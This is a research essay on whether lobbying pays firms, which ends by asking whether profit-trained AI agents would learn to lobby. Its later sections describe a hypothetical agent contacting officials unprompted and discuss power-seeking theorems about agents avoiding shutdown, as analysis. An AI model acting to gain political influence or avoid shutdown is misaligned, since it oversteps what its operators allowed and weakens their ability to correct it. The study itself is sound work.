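Universities are convenient to study because most can't legally make PAC contributions and Congress writes the value of each earmark into law. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) uses data on university lobbying and earmarks from the late 1990s. Its instrument is the share of each grant that a university keeps for running costs, which affects how much the university lobbies.

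The return depended on whether a university's senator or representative sat on an Appropriations Committee, the committee in each house that writes spending bills. For universities with neither, the average return was close to zero. It was $11 to $17 per dollar for universities with a senator on the Senate committee and $20 to $36 for those with a representative on the House committee. Most universities with a member on one of these committees did not lobby at all, which is odd if they knew about these returns.

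The marginal return was much lower. The published version of the paper, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), reports that 10% more lobbying brings 2.8% more earmarks for universities represented on the House committee and 3.5% more for those represented on the Senate committee. So the last dollar a university spends on lobbying brings in roughly a third as much as its average dollar, which is close to the ratio in Kang's energy model. A press column quoted in *Rent seeking in academia* (2005) gives $1.56 in extra earmarks for an extra $1 of lobbying. Earmarks also aren't profit, because the university has to spend most of the money on the project.

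Kang criticises the study on two grounds. First, the study implicitly assumes that a university that doesn't lobby gets no earmarks. Under that assumption, a university that spends $100,000 and receives $1 million gets a return of $10 per dollar. If it would have received $800,000 anyway, the lobbying brought in $200,000, or $2 per dollar. Second, the study ignores competition between universities. When one university's earmark comes out of another's, lobbying can be profitable for each university but bring universities as a whole no extra money, as in Tullock's contest.

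The result on committees matters for step 2 of the precedent argument, which holds that influence raises profit whatever the firm sells. Universities without an ally on the relevant committee gained little or nothing from lobbying, even if they wanted money as much as the others did.

### A climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 but never reached the Senate floor. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode produced what they believe is the first estimate of the social cost of lobbying against such climate policy (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). They estimated that lobbying on both sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42% (Big Think, *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate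 policy*). Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain.

Thirteen points is more than thirty times the largest effect Kang found. The studies don't directly conflict, because Waxman-Markey was one prominent and closely fought bill, while most of Kang's proposals died in committee regardless of lobbying. Lobbying probably has more effect when the outcome is in doubt. Kang cautions against applying her results to other issues or other Congresses.

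The $60 billion is a cost to society, not a return to the firms. It is the fall in the bill's chances multiplied by the benefits the public would have had from it. Calculating the firms' return would require knowing what the bill would have cost each of them. McMahon lists FedEx as the biggest spender on lobbying among the firms that stood to lose, at $35.84 million. If FedEx had spent all of that on this bill and caused the whole 13-point fall alone, the spending would have paid off only if the bill threatened to cost the company more than about $276 million. Because many firms were on the same side, each could take credit for only part of the fall, so the bill would have had to threaten FedEx with a much larger loss for the spending to pay off.

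### What investors think lobbying is worth

Share prices can be used to estimate the return on lobbying without valuing particular favours. On 3 January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scrutiny that followed made it harder for all lobbyists to exert influence. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) found that a firm that had spent $100,000 more on lobbying over the previous three years lost about $1.2 million more in market value around the plea, or $12 for each extra dollar spent. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* found a similar pattern when Congress tightened lobbying rules in 2007, with shares doing worse at firms that lobbied heavily for their size.

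The timing is useful because individual firms did not choose when Abramoff would plead guilty. But investors might have marked down heavy lobbyers for fear of prosecution or bad publicity, even if the lobbying had never earned anything. Borisov and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that some of the value of lobbying came from potentially unethical practices. If so, part of the $12 is a return on something closer to bribery, and a firm that keeps to ordinary lobbying would not earn that part.

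Studies of corporate tax rates cover more firms but control less well for selection. *Lobbying and Taxes*, a study of all US firms that publish accounts, found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower tax rates the next. For the average firm that lobbies, spending 1% more on lobbying was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. If lobbying caused the whole difference, a firm paying 30% could cut its rate to between 14% and 25% by spending 10% more on lobbying ($1.1 million instead of $1 million, for example). Few firms would pass up such a large return, so the estimate probably reflects differences between the firms as well as the effect of their lobbying.

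Some of the estimates below count the original dollar as part of the return, and others don't. For the climate bill, there is no estimate of what the firms themselves gained.

| Setting | Method | Return | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 tax holiday, 93 firms that lobbied (Alexander and colleagues) | Tax saved divided by lobbying | $220 per dollar | Credits lobbying with the whole saving |
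| 2004 tax holiday, 511 firms (Chen and colleagues) | Instrument: ideology of the firm's main ally in Congress | $32.35 per dollar on the first extra $1m, or $7.21 using total lobbying | Weak instrument, which may also reflect industry |
| 538 energy proposals, 2007–2008 (Kang) | Model of a lobbying contest | 137–152% net | Assumes that firms already spend the profit-maximising amount |
| University earmarks, late 1990s (de Figueiredo and Silverman) | Instrument: share of grants kept for running costs | $11–36 per dollar with a member on the right committee, about zero without | Assumes no earmarks without lobbying, and no competition |
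| Waxman-Markey climate bill (Meng and Rode) | Statistical analysis of lobbying records | 13 points off the bill's chances | Measures the cost to society, not the gain to firms |
| Abramoff's guilty plea, 2006 (Borisov and colleagues) | Change in share prices | $12 of market value per dollar | Investors may have feared prosecution or bad publicity |
| Tax rates of listed firms (*Lobbying and Taxes*) | Lobbying compared with next year's tax rate | Rate 0.5–1.6 points lower for 1% more lobbying | Too large to be believed as an effect of lobbying alone |

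## If lobbying pays, why do firms spend so little on politics?

Firms spend little on American politics compared with what the government can give them or take away. Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when campaign spending was about $200 million. At a reasonable rate of return, donors could have expected $250 million to $300 million back, yet hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending and regulatory costs were at stake. If favours cost so little, firms should have kept buying more until the returns fell to a normal level. Economists call the gap between the spending and the stakes the Tullock puzzle.

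Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, made the same comparison for several industries around the 2000 elections:

| Industry | Gifts to candidates and parties, 2000 | What the government provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence contractors | $13.2m | $134bn in procurement contracts (2000) |
| Oil and gas | $33.6m | $1.7bn in subsidies to the energy industry (1999) |
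| Crop producers and processors | $3.3m | $22.1bn in loans and price supports (2000) |
| Dairy producers | $1.3m | Almost $1bn in price supports (2002 farm act) |

The table understates what the favours cost, because the Pentagon would buy weapons even if no contractor ever gave a cent. The return depends on how much the gifts changed, which Stratmann estimated for a 1985 House vote on the sugar subsidy. By his figures, $3,000 from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a member's vote, and without the gifts the House would have ended the subsidy by 210 votes to 203 instead of keeping it by 267 to 146. The 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000. The subsidy was worth about $1.1 billion a year to the industry, so over five years the industry would have earned more than $26,000 for each dollar it gave.

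Forty percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no political action committee (PAC), and in about a third of industries no firm had one, even though a return like that should have attracted many firms.

Tullock wrote about campaign money, but political spending is still puzzlingly small when lobbying is included. Interest groups spent only $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–1998, about ten times as much as on PAC contributions. Today's AI developers spend a few million dollars a year on lobbying, a tiny fraction of their revenue.

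### Giving for pleasure

Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that most donors aren't investing. Campaigns and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and about $2.4 billion of it came from some 21 million individuals. They gave roughly $115 each, which is too little to buy a tax break. On this account, their giving is what economists call consumption. People give to politics much as they give to public radio, because they care about the cause, enjoy taking part, or have a friend who asked.

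Campaign spending should rise with people's incomes if giving is consumption, and with the size of government if it is investment, because a larger government means there is more to win. Nationally, incomes and government have grown together, so Ansolabehere and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, using races for governor between 1976 and 2000. When income per head rose by 1%, campaign spending per head rose by about 1.2%. State government spending had no detectable effect of its own, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

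Rich executives with a stake in their firms' success gave little more of their income to politics than the country as a whole. A study of 94 top executives at 12 large corporations found that they gave an average of $7,500 over two years, including $3,000 to their own company's PAC. That was about 0.05% of their pay, while the country spent 0.04% of its income on campaigns.

This explains total giving better than it explains corporate giving. Corporate PACs favour committee chairs, party leaders and likely winners more than individuals and ideological groups do. They seem to give as an investment, but they give very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues think small donors are the reason, because politicians who can raise more money from the public don't need to sell policy for it. In safe House seats, PACs supplied 46% of campaign money and individuals 48%, but in the closest races the figures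 were 31% and 60%.

If so, contributions should have little effect on how members vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in three out of four tests contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. They also analyzed members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, which rates them from 0 to 100 on votes that matter to business. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member only with that same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

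However, recorded votes are the most public thing a legislator does. A member who wanted to return a donor's favor might prefer to do it in committee or by calling an agency, and a study of votes would miss both.

### Share prices after close elections

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch avoided having to identify specific favours by looking at the donor's share price, which should rise if investors expect the new official to help. Successful firms tend to back winners, so the researchers used only races that ended within five points of a tie, where luck largely decided who won. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), their data covered 18,744 races for Congress, governor and state legislature between 1980 and 2010, and nearly 150,000 donations from corporate PACs.

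When a firm's candidate won, its shares gained an average of 0.05%, which could easily be chance. The researchers also found no clear gain when they looked separately at Senate races, governors' races, large firms and small firms. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the data rule out a gain of more than 0.3% of the firm's value for each extra official it has supported.

This is less damaging to the investment view than it sounds. The median firm in the data was worth about $1 billion, and its PAC gave $3,750 in an election cycle. A 0.05% gain in value would be worth $500,000 to that firm, and a 0.3% gain would be worth $3 million, or 800 times what it gave. So the study can't distinguish a worthless gift from a very profitable one. It does show that one more ally in office makes little difference to a typical firm.

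The Cato summary adds that a contribution may be profitable for a firm but not for the managers who provide most of its PAC's money. A manager who owns a thousandth of the company would gain only $500 if its value rose by $500,000, and she would gain that much whether or not she had contributed.

Close races also leave out the most powerful members of Congress, who usually win easily. Spenkuch gives the example of the chairman of the House tax-writing committee. The researchers therefore ran a second test, using daily betting-market odds on 119 Senate races that didn't have to end in a near tie. Donors' share prices didn't respond when their candidate's chances changed. But neither test covers a chairman who is certain of re-election, the kind of politician corporate PACs prefer.

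Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2013) used the same idea and found a large gain. It studied special elections, which fill a seat when a member dies or resigns. Each takes place on its own day, so investors aren't reacting to hundreds of other results. Firms that had backed a narrow winner outperformed those that had backed a narrow loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value, depending on the statistical method. Those figures come from a draft, and the published version, Akey (2015), puts the difference at 3%. Even this is ten times the largest effect consistent with the larger study.

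Akey had only 13 close special elections and 97 firms, and most of the difference came from a fall in the shares of firms that had backed the loser. The result held when he left out the elections with the most extreme share movements, and donors in special elections that weren't close showed no such gap. Still, the larger sample is probably a better guide to the average firm. Do, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, likewise call Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's paper the most thorough on the subject.

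Akey doubts that a few thousand dollars could earn so much. He treats the donation as a visible sign of a wider relationship, because the firms in his data spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress.

Do and colleagues studied firms with a director who had been at university with a candidate, a tie that didn't depend on gifts. When the classmate narrowly won a seat in Congress, the firm's shares did 3.2% worse over the following week than those of firms whose director's classmate had narrowly lost. The drop came mostly from candidates who were moving up from state politics. The researchers think that such politicians could do more for their friends in the state capital, where fewer people were watching. Consistent with this, the drop was larger where Craigslist, a website for free classified advertisements, had weakened the local newspapers. In races for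 governor, *Political Connections and Firm Value*, by Do, Lee and Nguyen, found that firms with similar ties to the winner gained 3.89%, and more in corrupt states.

A friend's victory can therefore help or hurt a firm, depending on the office, and an average over many offices may hide both effects. This can't fully explain the null result for campaign gifts, because Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found no effect for governors either.

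### When the rules on giving changed

If political gifts earn high returns, a ban on them should lower the share prices of firms that give a lot. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, tested this on the Fortune 500. In December 2003 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a ban on "soft money", the unlimited gifts that companies had been making to political parties. Experts had not known how the court would rule. If returns were very high, the big donors should have lost 1% to 5% of their value. The 50 companies that had each given at least $1 million lost 0.1% that day, while companies that had given little or nothing lost 0.8%.

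The researchers also looked at 13 dates between 1971 and 1976 on which Congress, the courts or regulators shaped the rules that let companies set up PACs. On ten of them, shares of companies that had a PAC or soon formed one did worse than their usual relation to the market predicted.

Such tests can detect only enormous returns. In the researchers' own example, a company with $5 billion in profit that gave $1 million and doubled its money would add 0.02% to its profit, which no investor would notice. A company barred from giving soft money can also spend the money on something else. Investors did react to the Abramoff scandal, which threatened lobbying as a whole. This suggests they thought lobbying was worth more than gifts.

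### Contracts and grants

The clearest gains from campaign gifts come from cases where a politician could direct public money to a particular firm. Boas and colleagues studied candidates for federal deputy in Brazil. Public-works firms that gave to a candidate of the ruling Workers' Party could expect extra government contracts worth at least 14 times their gifts if the candidate won. They gained nothing from backing winners from allied parties. But a firm has to pay for the work out of its contract revenue. With a profit margin of 10%, it would keep $1.40 for each dollar it gave to a winner, and it would lose whatever it gave to losers. At that lower bound, the gifts are only a decent investment.

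In 2009 the US Congress passed a stimulus package of roughly $800 billion, and state governments had almost complete freedom to choose which companies would carry out many of the projects. *Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier* (Choi, Penciakova and Saffie, 2021) compares firms in the same state and industry that had backed the same number of candidates in close state legislative races. Firms whose candidates had won were 38% more likely to get a grant, and their grants were 10% larger. A 38% increase can still be small in absolute terms, since a firm with a 2% chance of a grant would rise to about 2.8%. The stimulus created or saved an average of 27.2 jobs per million dollars, but favouritism reduced that by about seven in states where the share going to connected firms was one standard deviation higher.

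The typical donor in Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's study is a listed company worth about $1 billion, and the researchers looked for evidence of political favours in its share price. A road contract wouldn't show up in the share price of a company that size, but it might be a good year's work for a small builder, and small and medium-sized firms got a significant share of the stimulus grants. Choi and colleagues looked for favours directly, in public records of who received the money.

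Federal and state politicians also had different favours to give. A member of Congress who wants to help a donor usually needs a majority, while a state official who picks contractors can act alone. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that districts with influential members of Congress received no more stimulus money than others, which suggests that the favours came from the people who chose the contractors. Do and colleagues think the press also watches state politicians less closely.

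Firms gain much less from general policy, where nobody can act alone. On the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, existing policy usually survived, and the amount of money on each side did little to predict who won. Money may still have mattered, because an industry that won its rule years earlier only needs to keep it, and a study that starts from today's rules would record that success as no change.

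### Reasons for a profit-seeker to spend little

A firm that cares only about profit may spend little on politics because spending more would achieve little. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, which defends corporate PACs, quotes Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch as saying that a gift must buy access, the access must change what the official does, and that must change policy. If each step works one time in ten, the gift works one time in a thousand, so giving $10,000 makes sense only if the favour is worth more than $10 million. Trying to change who wins is no cheaper. According to Ansolabehere and colleagues, $100,000 in extra spending probably moves the vote in a typical House race by no more than one percentage point.

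This explanation is fully consistent with profit maximisation and resolves much of the puzzle. Tullock compared political spending with everything the government controls, but a firm should compare it with the part its own money can change. Kang estimates that in energy lobbying, too, the stakes are large and the effects of spending are tiny.

Firms spend little on politics partly because they can't sue a politician who takes the money and does nothing. In *Political Quid Pro Quo Agreements* (Großer, Reuben and Tymula, 2013), experimental subjects played a firm and political candidates, and the firm tried to buy less redistribution. The firm never succeeded when they dealt with each other only once. With repeated meetings, it succeeded in about 40% of groups, and even then its spending wasn't always profitable. A firm that expects to need only one favour therefore has good reason not to spend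 money on politics.

Free-riding is also consistent with profit maximisation. Most of the companies that used the 2004 tax holiday had not lobbied for it, and they paid the same low rate as those that had. It made sense for each of them to let others pay for the lobbying, even if companies as a group then spent less than would have suited them. But free-riding can't explain why firms spend little on lobbying for contracts, pardons and other favours that go to one firm.

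Rival lobbies help to explain why Baumgartner and colleagues found so little link between money and results, since rich groups often face each other. But they don't explain why firms spend so little, because competition should push spending up. In Tullock's raffle, two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90%. Real firms spend far less, so either money has much less effect on the outcome than in the raffle, or firms aren't competing as hard as the model assumes.

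Most corporate gifts to candidates fall well below the legal limits, so the limits do not explain why firms spend so little. In 2000 a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 over a two-year election cycle, but only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates came near that limit, and the average corporate gift was about $1,400. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated that if every active corporate, trade and union PAC had given the maximum to every member running for re-election, the total would have been about $10 billion, some 40 times what they gave. Since 2010, companies have also been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs.

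The law forbids firms to pay for a political decision. FirstEnergy broke that law when it and a subsidiary spent about $60 million to win one Ohio subsidy, roughly 40% of what all corporate PACs gave to congressional candidates in the 2024 cycle. This is only one case, but it suggests that firms would spend far more on politics if they could count on getting the decisions they paid for.

### Managers' tastes and politicians' threats

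Some corporate giving may serve managers rather than the firm. PACs raise money at events with famous politicians, and Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that executives may value being part of the Washington establishment. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch add that nobody in a firm can easily tell whether its gifts are working, so managers can keep making them for years without a return.

If this were common, politically active firms should do worse than others. Hadani and Schuler found that large US firms that spent more on politics tended to have lower market values, except in regulated industries. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* calls the evidence mixed, citing studies with results in both directions, and Shapiro and Dowson (2012) argue that the negative studies fail to show harm to shareholders. The selection problem affects most of this work, because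 a firm in trouble with the government has more reason to spend on politics, and its shares may be low because of the trouble.

A profit-maximising firm wouldn't spend money on its managers' pleasures. Such spending also makes the puzzle harder, because firms must then spend even less for profit than the records show. And it weakens step 3 of the precedent argument, since an AI agent rewarded on profit has no reason to want dinner with a senator unless it raises profit.

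The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in *Money for Nothing* (1997) that politicians often start the exchange. A legislator threatens an industry with a new tax or price control, then drops the threat once the industry contributes. Paying is rational for a firm if it costs less than the tax would. This could explain why donors' share prices don't rise when their candidate wins, since the firms paid only to avoid a loss. But a firm should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid a $10 million tax, so the theory predicts payments much larger than $1,400. Contributions made under threat are also weak evidence that the pursuit of profit leads firms to seek influence, because the politician started the exchange.

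*Either with Us or Against Us* mentions that a firm may also give to learn early what politicians are likely to do, or to signal that it will fight new regulation. Giving for either reason could be profitable without changing any vote, so a firm could be right to give even if every study of votes found no effect.

### Influence that nobody reports

Firms may also spend more on influence than public records show. In 1998, fifteen large corporations gave $1.6 billion to charity and $16 million to political campaigns, according to figures that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite. If 1% of the charitable giving had a political purpose, that amount would equal their campaign contributions.

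Some corporate spending on politics probably isn't counted as political. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) found that the charitable foundations of large US companies give more in a congressional district when its representative joins a committee that matters to the company. A hospital or a museum gets the money, and the representative can claim some of the credit with voters. The company doesn't have to report the gift as political, and the gift is tax-deductible.

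This is consistent with profit-maximising. A company that wanted influence would choose channels that are legal, cheap and hard for critics to see, and would rely little on campaign gifts. Its total spending could still be small, because hidden spending also has to earn a return, but low spending in the public records is poor evidence that a firm isn't seeking influence.

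## Does training on profit give an AI agent the incentives of a firm?

Firms usually spend money on politics because someone in the firm expects a return. An AI agent trained on profit can come to act as if it expected a return even if no one, including the agent, has worked out why the action is profitable. Whether such training would lead an agent to lobby as a firm does therefore depends on how profit shapes the behavior of each.

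### How profit shapes a firm

Profit partly decides which firms survive. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this happens whatever their managers intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which travellers will keep going, although none of them planned it. Similarly, if some firms happened to lobby and it was profitable, those firms would grow at the expense of the others, and lobbying would become common without any manager having calculated its return.

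This pressure is weaker than it sounds. A firm needs only positive profits to survive, and Alchian compared business to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. About nine in ten listed American firms don't lobby the federal government in their own name, and they stay in business. Long survival is also poor evidence that a practice works. In an example Alchian borrowed, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that has lobbied and prospered for a century could likewise have survived by luck.

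Managers also copy what successful firms visibly do, often without knowing which part of it caused the success. They try things and keep what works, but Alchian thought trial and error a poor guide in business. A firm can't rerun last year without lobbying to see what the lobbying contributed. A firm that takes only immediately profitable steps is also like Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Lobbying usually lowers profit at first, because the firm pays for it before receiving any favour.

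Firms overcome this difficulty because people can plan. An executive can read that a tax bill is coming, estimate what it would cost, and hire the firm's first lobbyist. Her pay may give her a reason to do so. Suppose she receives 1% of each year's profit, and the firm could spend $3 million on lobbying this year to gain $6 million next year. Lobbying would cost her $30,000 now and bring her $60,000 later, so she gains from it unless she expects to leave before the money arrives. Share prices correct some of this short-sightedness, because investors who expect the $6 million will pay more for the company today.

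### How reward changes an agent

A developer who trains an agent on profit doesn't usually run many agents and wait for the unprofitable ones to go bankrupt. The training procedure adjusts one model a little after each batch of attempts. Many methods build on the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

Δθ = α × (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the model's weights and Δθ is the change in them. π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Σ sums these directions over all the actions in the attempt. R is the attempt's total reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward of similar attempts, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

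The procedure makes everything the model did in an attempt a little more likely if the attempt earned more than usual, and a little less likely if it earned less. In the simulated trading firm described earlier, the +3 for a lone winner and the −1 for each loser were R − b multiplied by four.

The formula has no term for why an action was profitable. If a profitable attempt included a useful price cut and a pointless email, training makes both more likely. The email's effect on training averages out only over many attempts, as it appears about as often in bad ones as in good ones.

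In one respect, an agent in training is better placed than Alchian's managers to learn from trial and error. The developer can return to the same saved moment, play it out several times and compare the results, which a firm cannot do. Because R covers the whole attempt, the method can also reinforce a step that loses money at first, as long as the agent earns it back before the attempt ends.

### What an agent needs in order to learn lobbying

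Take an agent that makes one choice per attempt, to lobby or to do ordinary work, and lobbies with probability p. Let θ be a single number that controls p, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). When the agent lobbies, the formula moves θ by α(R − b)(1 − p). When it works, the formula moves θ by −α(R − b)p. Weighting these by how often each happens gives

average change in θ = α × p × (1 − p) × (L − W),

where L is the average reward of the attempts in which the agent lobbied and W the average of those in which it worked. (The baseline b cancels out.) The agent learns to lobby only if this number is positive and large enough to matter, which takes three things:

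1. Lobbying is available. An agent with no way to reach an official, directly or through somebody else, has no p to raise.
2. The agent sometimes tries it. If p is almost zero, so is the whole product, however well lobbying would have paid.
3. It pays within the period that the reward counts. L includes only money that arrives before the episode ends, and it must exceed W.

An agent has to try lobbying before it can learn to do it, and an agent that rarely tries learns slowly. With α at 0.1 and lobbying worth 3 more than work, the average change takes p from 1% to 50% in about 360 attempts. Starting from 0.1% it takes about 3,400, and starting from one in a million it takes more than three million. Lobbying also requires several actions. If an agent has to find the right official, learn the rule, draft an argument and send it, and has a 10% chance of doing each, it completes all four once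 in 10,000 attempts.

Whether the agent learns to lobby can depend on when the payoff arrives. Suppose an episode lasts three months and ordinary business earns 10 in that time. Lobbying in the first month costs 3 and wins a rule worth 6, which takes effect either in the second month or in the fifth, after the episode has ended.

| When the 6 arrives | Reward with lobbying | Reward without | What training does |
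| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second month, inside the episode | 10 − 3 + 6 = 13 | 10 | Makes lobbying more likely |
| Fifth month, after it ends | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 | Makes lobbying less likely |

The business gains 3 from lobbying in both cases, but in the late case the agent learns to avoid it, as the executive would if she were about to retire. If the next episode continues from where this one stopped, the payoff of 6 eventually counts, but the formula credits it to whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. If each episode restarts from a saved moment, as in the simulated trading firm, the payoff never arrives.

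A developer can make the agent take later profits into account, deliberately or not. One way is to replace the cut-off with a discount, so that a reward k steps later counts for γ^k of its value. With γ at 0.99, the 6 is worth more than the 3 if it comes within 68 steps. Another way is to reward the estimated value of the business at the end of the episode instead of the profit so far. A good estimate would include the coming 6, much as a share price includes expected profits.

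The example is also unrealistic in making the favour certain. Kang's estimates imply that even a firm could hardly learn from its own results whether lobbying Congress works, so training on results would be a slow way to teach an agent to lobby. Training could more easily teach the agent to influence people who decide quickly and often, such as a buyer choosing between suppliers or an inspector who can pass a delivery the same day.

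### A model that already knows how firms lobby

The text a language model learns from already covers how companies deal with governments, so the model doesn't need to discover lobbying by chance. Profit training might then matter only by strengthening a general tendency to identify what is reducing profit and who could change it.

Suppose the model learns this habit while dealing with suppliers and prices. It does better on attempts where it asks the question, so training makes it ask more often. Later the owner connects the model to an email account, and the city proposes a rule on refrigerated lorries that would cost the business money. Asking the same question now leads the model to the city's transport department. Nobody rewarded it for writing to an official, and an inspection of its training attempts would find no lobbying.

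On this route, the model can lobby without having tried it before, as long as lobbying is available when it acts. It relies on its own forecast of the payoff rather than on a payoff inside the episode. Alchian's firms copied practices they had seen succeed elsewhere, and a model trained on text can copy practices that succeeded for the thousands of firms described in that text.

It is less clear how far ahead such a model would plan. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists weaknesses in the argument that AI threatens human survival. One is that short-term goals give little reason to gather resources. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game earning money to invest in better chess. Similarly, if training on three-month episodes leaves an agent caring only about the current three months, the agent has no reason to work for a law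 two years off. Grace thinks short-term training might naturally produce agents with long-term goals, but is unsure.

Grace also describes AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but not by every means. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they don't try to take control of everybody's minds, because they are only "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". This is a reasonable objection to the more extreme forecasts, but it is much weaker against lobbying, since people who try to make large companies profitable do hire lobbyists. An agent that behaved as they do would lobby too, even without an unusual drive for power.

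### A theorem about most rewards

Some researchers argue that an agent would seek influence whatever its reward, because influence helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known formal result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward possible.

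Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

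Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two draws, so its power is 2/3.

The theorem compares actions that lead into separate parts of the world. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, the action with more options is optimal for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if you take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, the action with more options is optimal in at least as many of these reassignments as the other. Say an agent can end up shut down, in London or in Paris, and these outcomes have rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders,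 so the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

The majority can be larger when there are more alternatives. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in one small example. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

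The results hold only if the world is finite, the agent can see which state it is in and acts perfectly, and the options match in the way described. The result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say that trained agents rarely act optimally and that they haven't proved that highly intelligent AI will seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

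Even a perfect agent doesn't always do best by choosing the move that gives it the most power. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one move leaves three end states within reach and another leaves only two of those three. The first move gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to the end state with the highest reward.

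Turner and colleagues also discuss agents that don't yet know their world. A person could pick the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Similarly, if only one of an astronomically large number of actions leads to some outcome, a learner will almost certainly never find it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an optimal agent, which in effect has already tried everything.

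The theorem applies less well to buying influence than to avoiding shutdown. An agent that spends 3 on lobbying may gain an ally, but it has 3 less to spend on stock. Its new options don't contain a copy of its old ones unless the ally reliably brings the money back, and findings on the returns to lobbying differ about how often that happens. The theorem is also indirect evidence about a profit-rewarded agent. The agent's developer has already chosen the reward, so she can ask directly whether influence raises profit, and the corporate record is more relevant to that question than a count of all possible rewards.

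### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. Writers on AI often conflate the two. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity must also show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

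He raises three objections to the theorem:

- Turner and colleagues' formal results are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and it takes a further argument to get from there to disempowering people. An agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from power in their sense.
- The danger may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states from which the agent can't return. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour going there. If Turner's side answers that a clever agent would see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, then counting states no longer predicts what agents do.
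- An agent acts on the values it has, and learning doesn't hand out values by shuffling them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one.

Most of Thorstad's objections address a much larger conclusion than that agents will lobby. He accepts that people pursue money and other forms of power in moderation, and writing to a regulator is closer to that than to robbing a bank. His third objection may help the precedent argument. If an agent's training determines its values, then training it on profit is a reason to expect it to do what profit requires, whatever a shuffled set of rewards would favour. But his distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do applies fully to step 5. A developer who trains a model on profit has usually also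 trained it to be honest and to follow instructions, and those habits could keep it from doing what profit requires.

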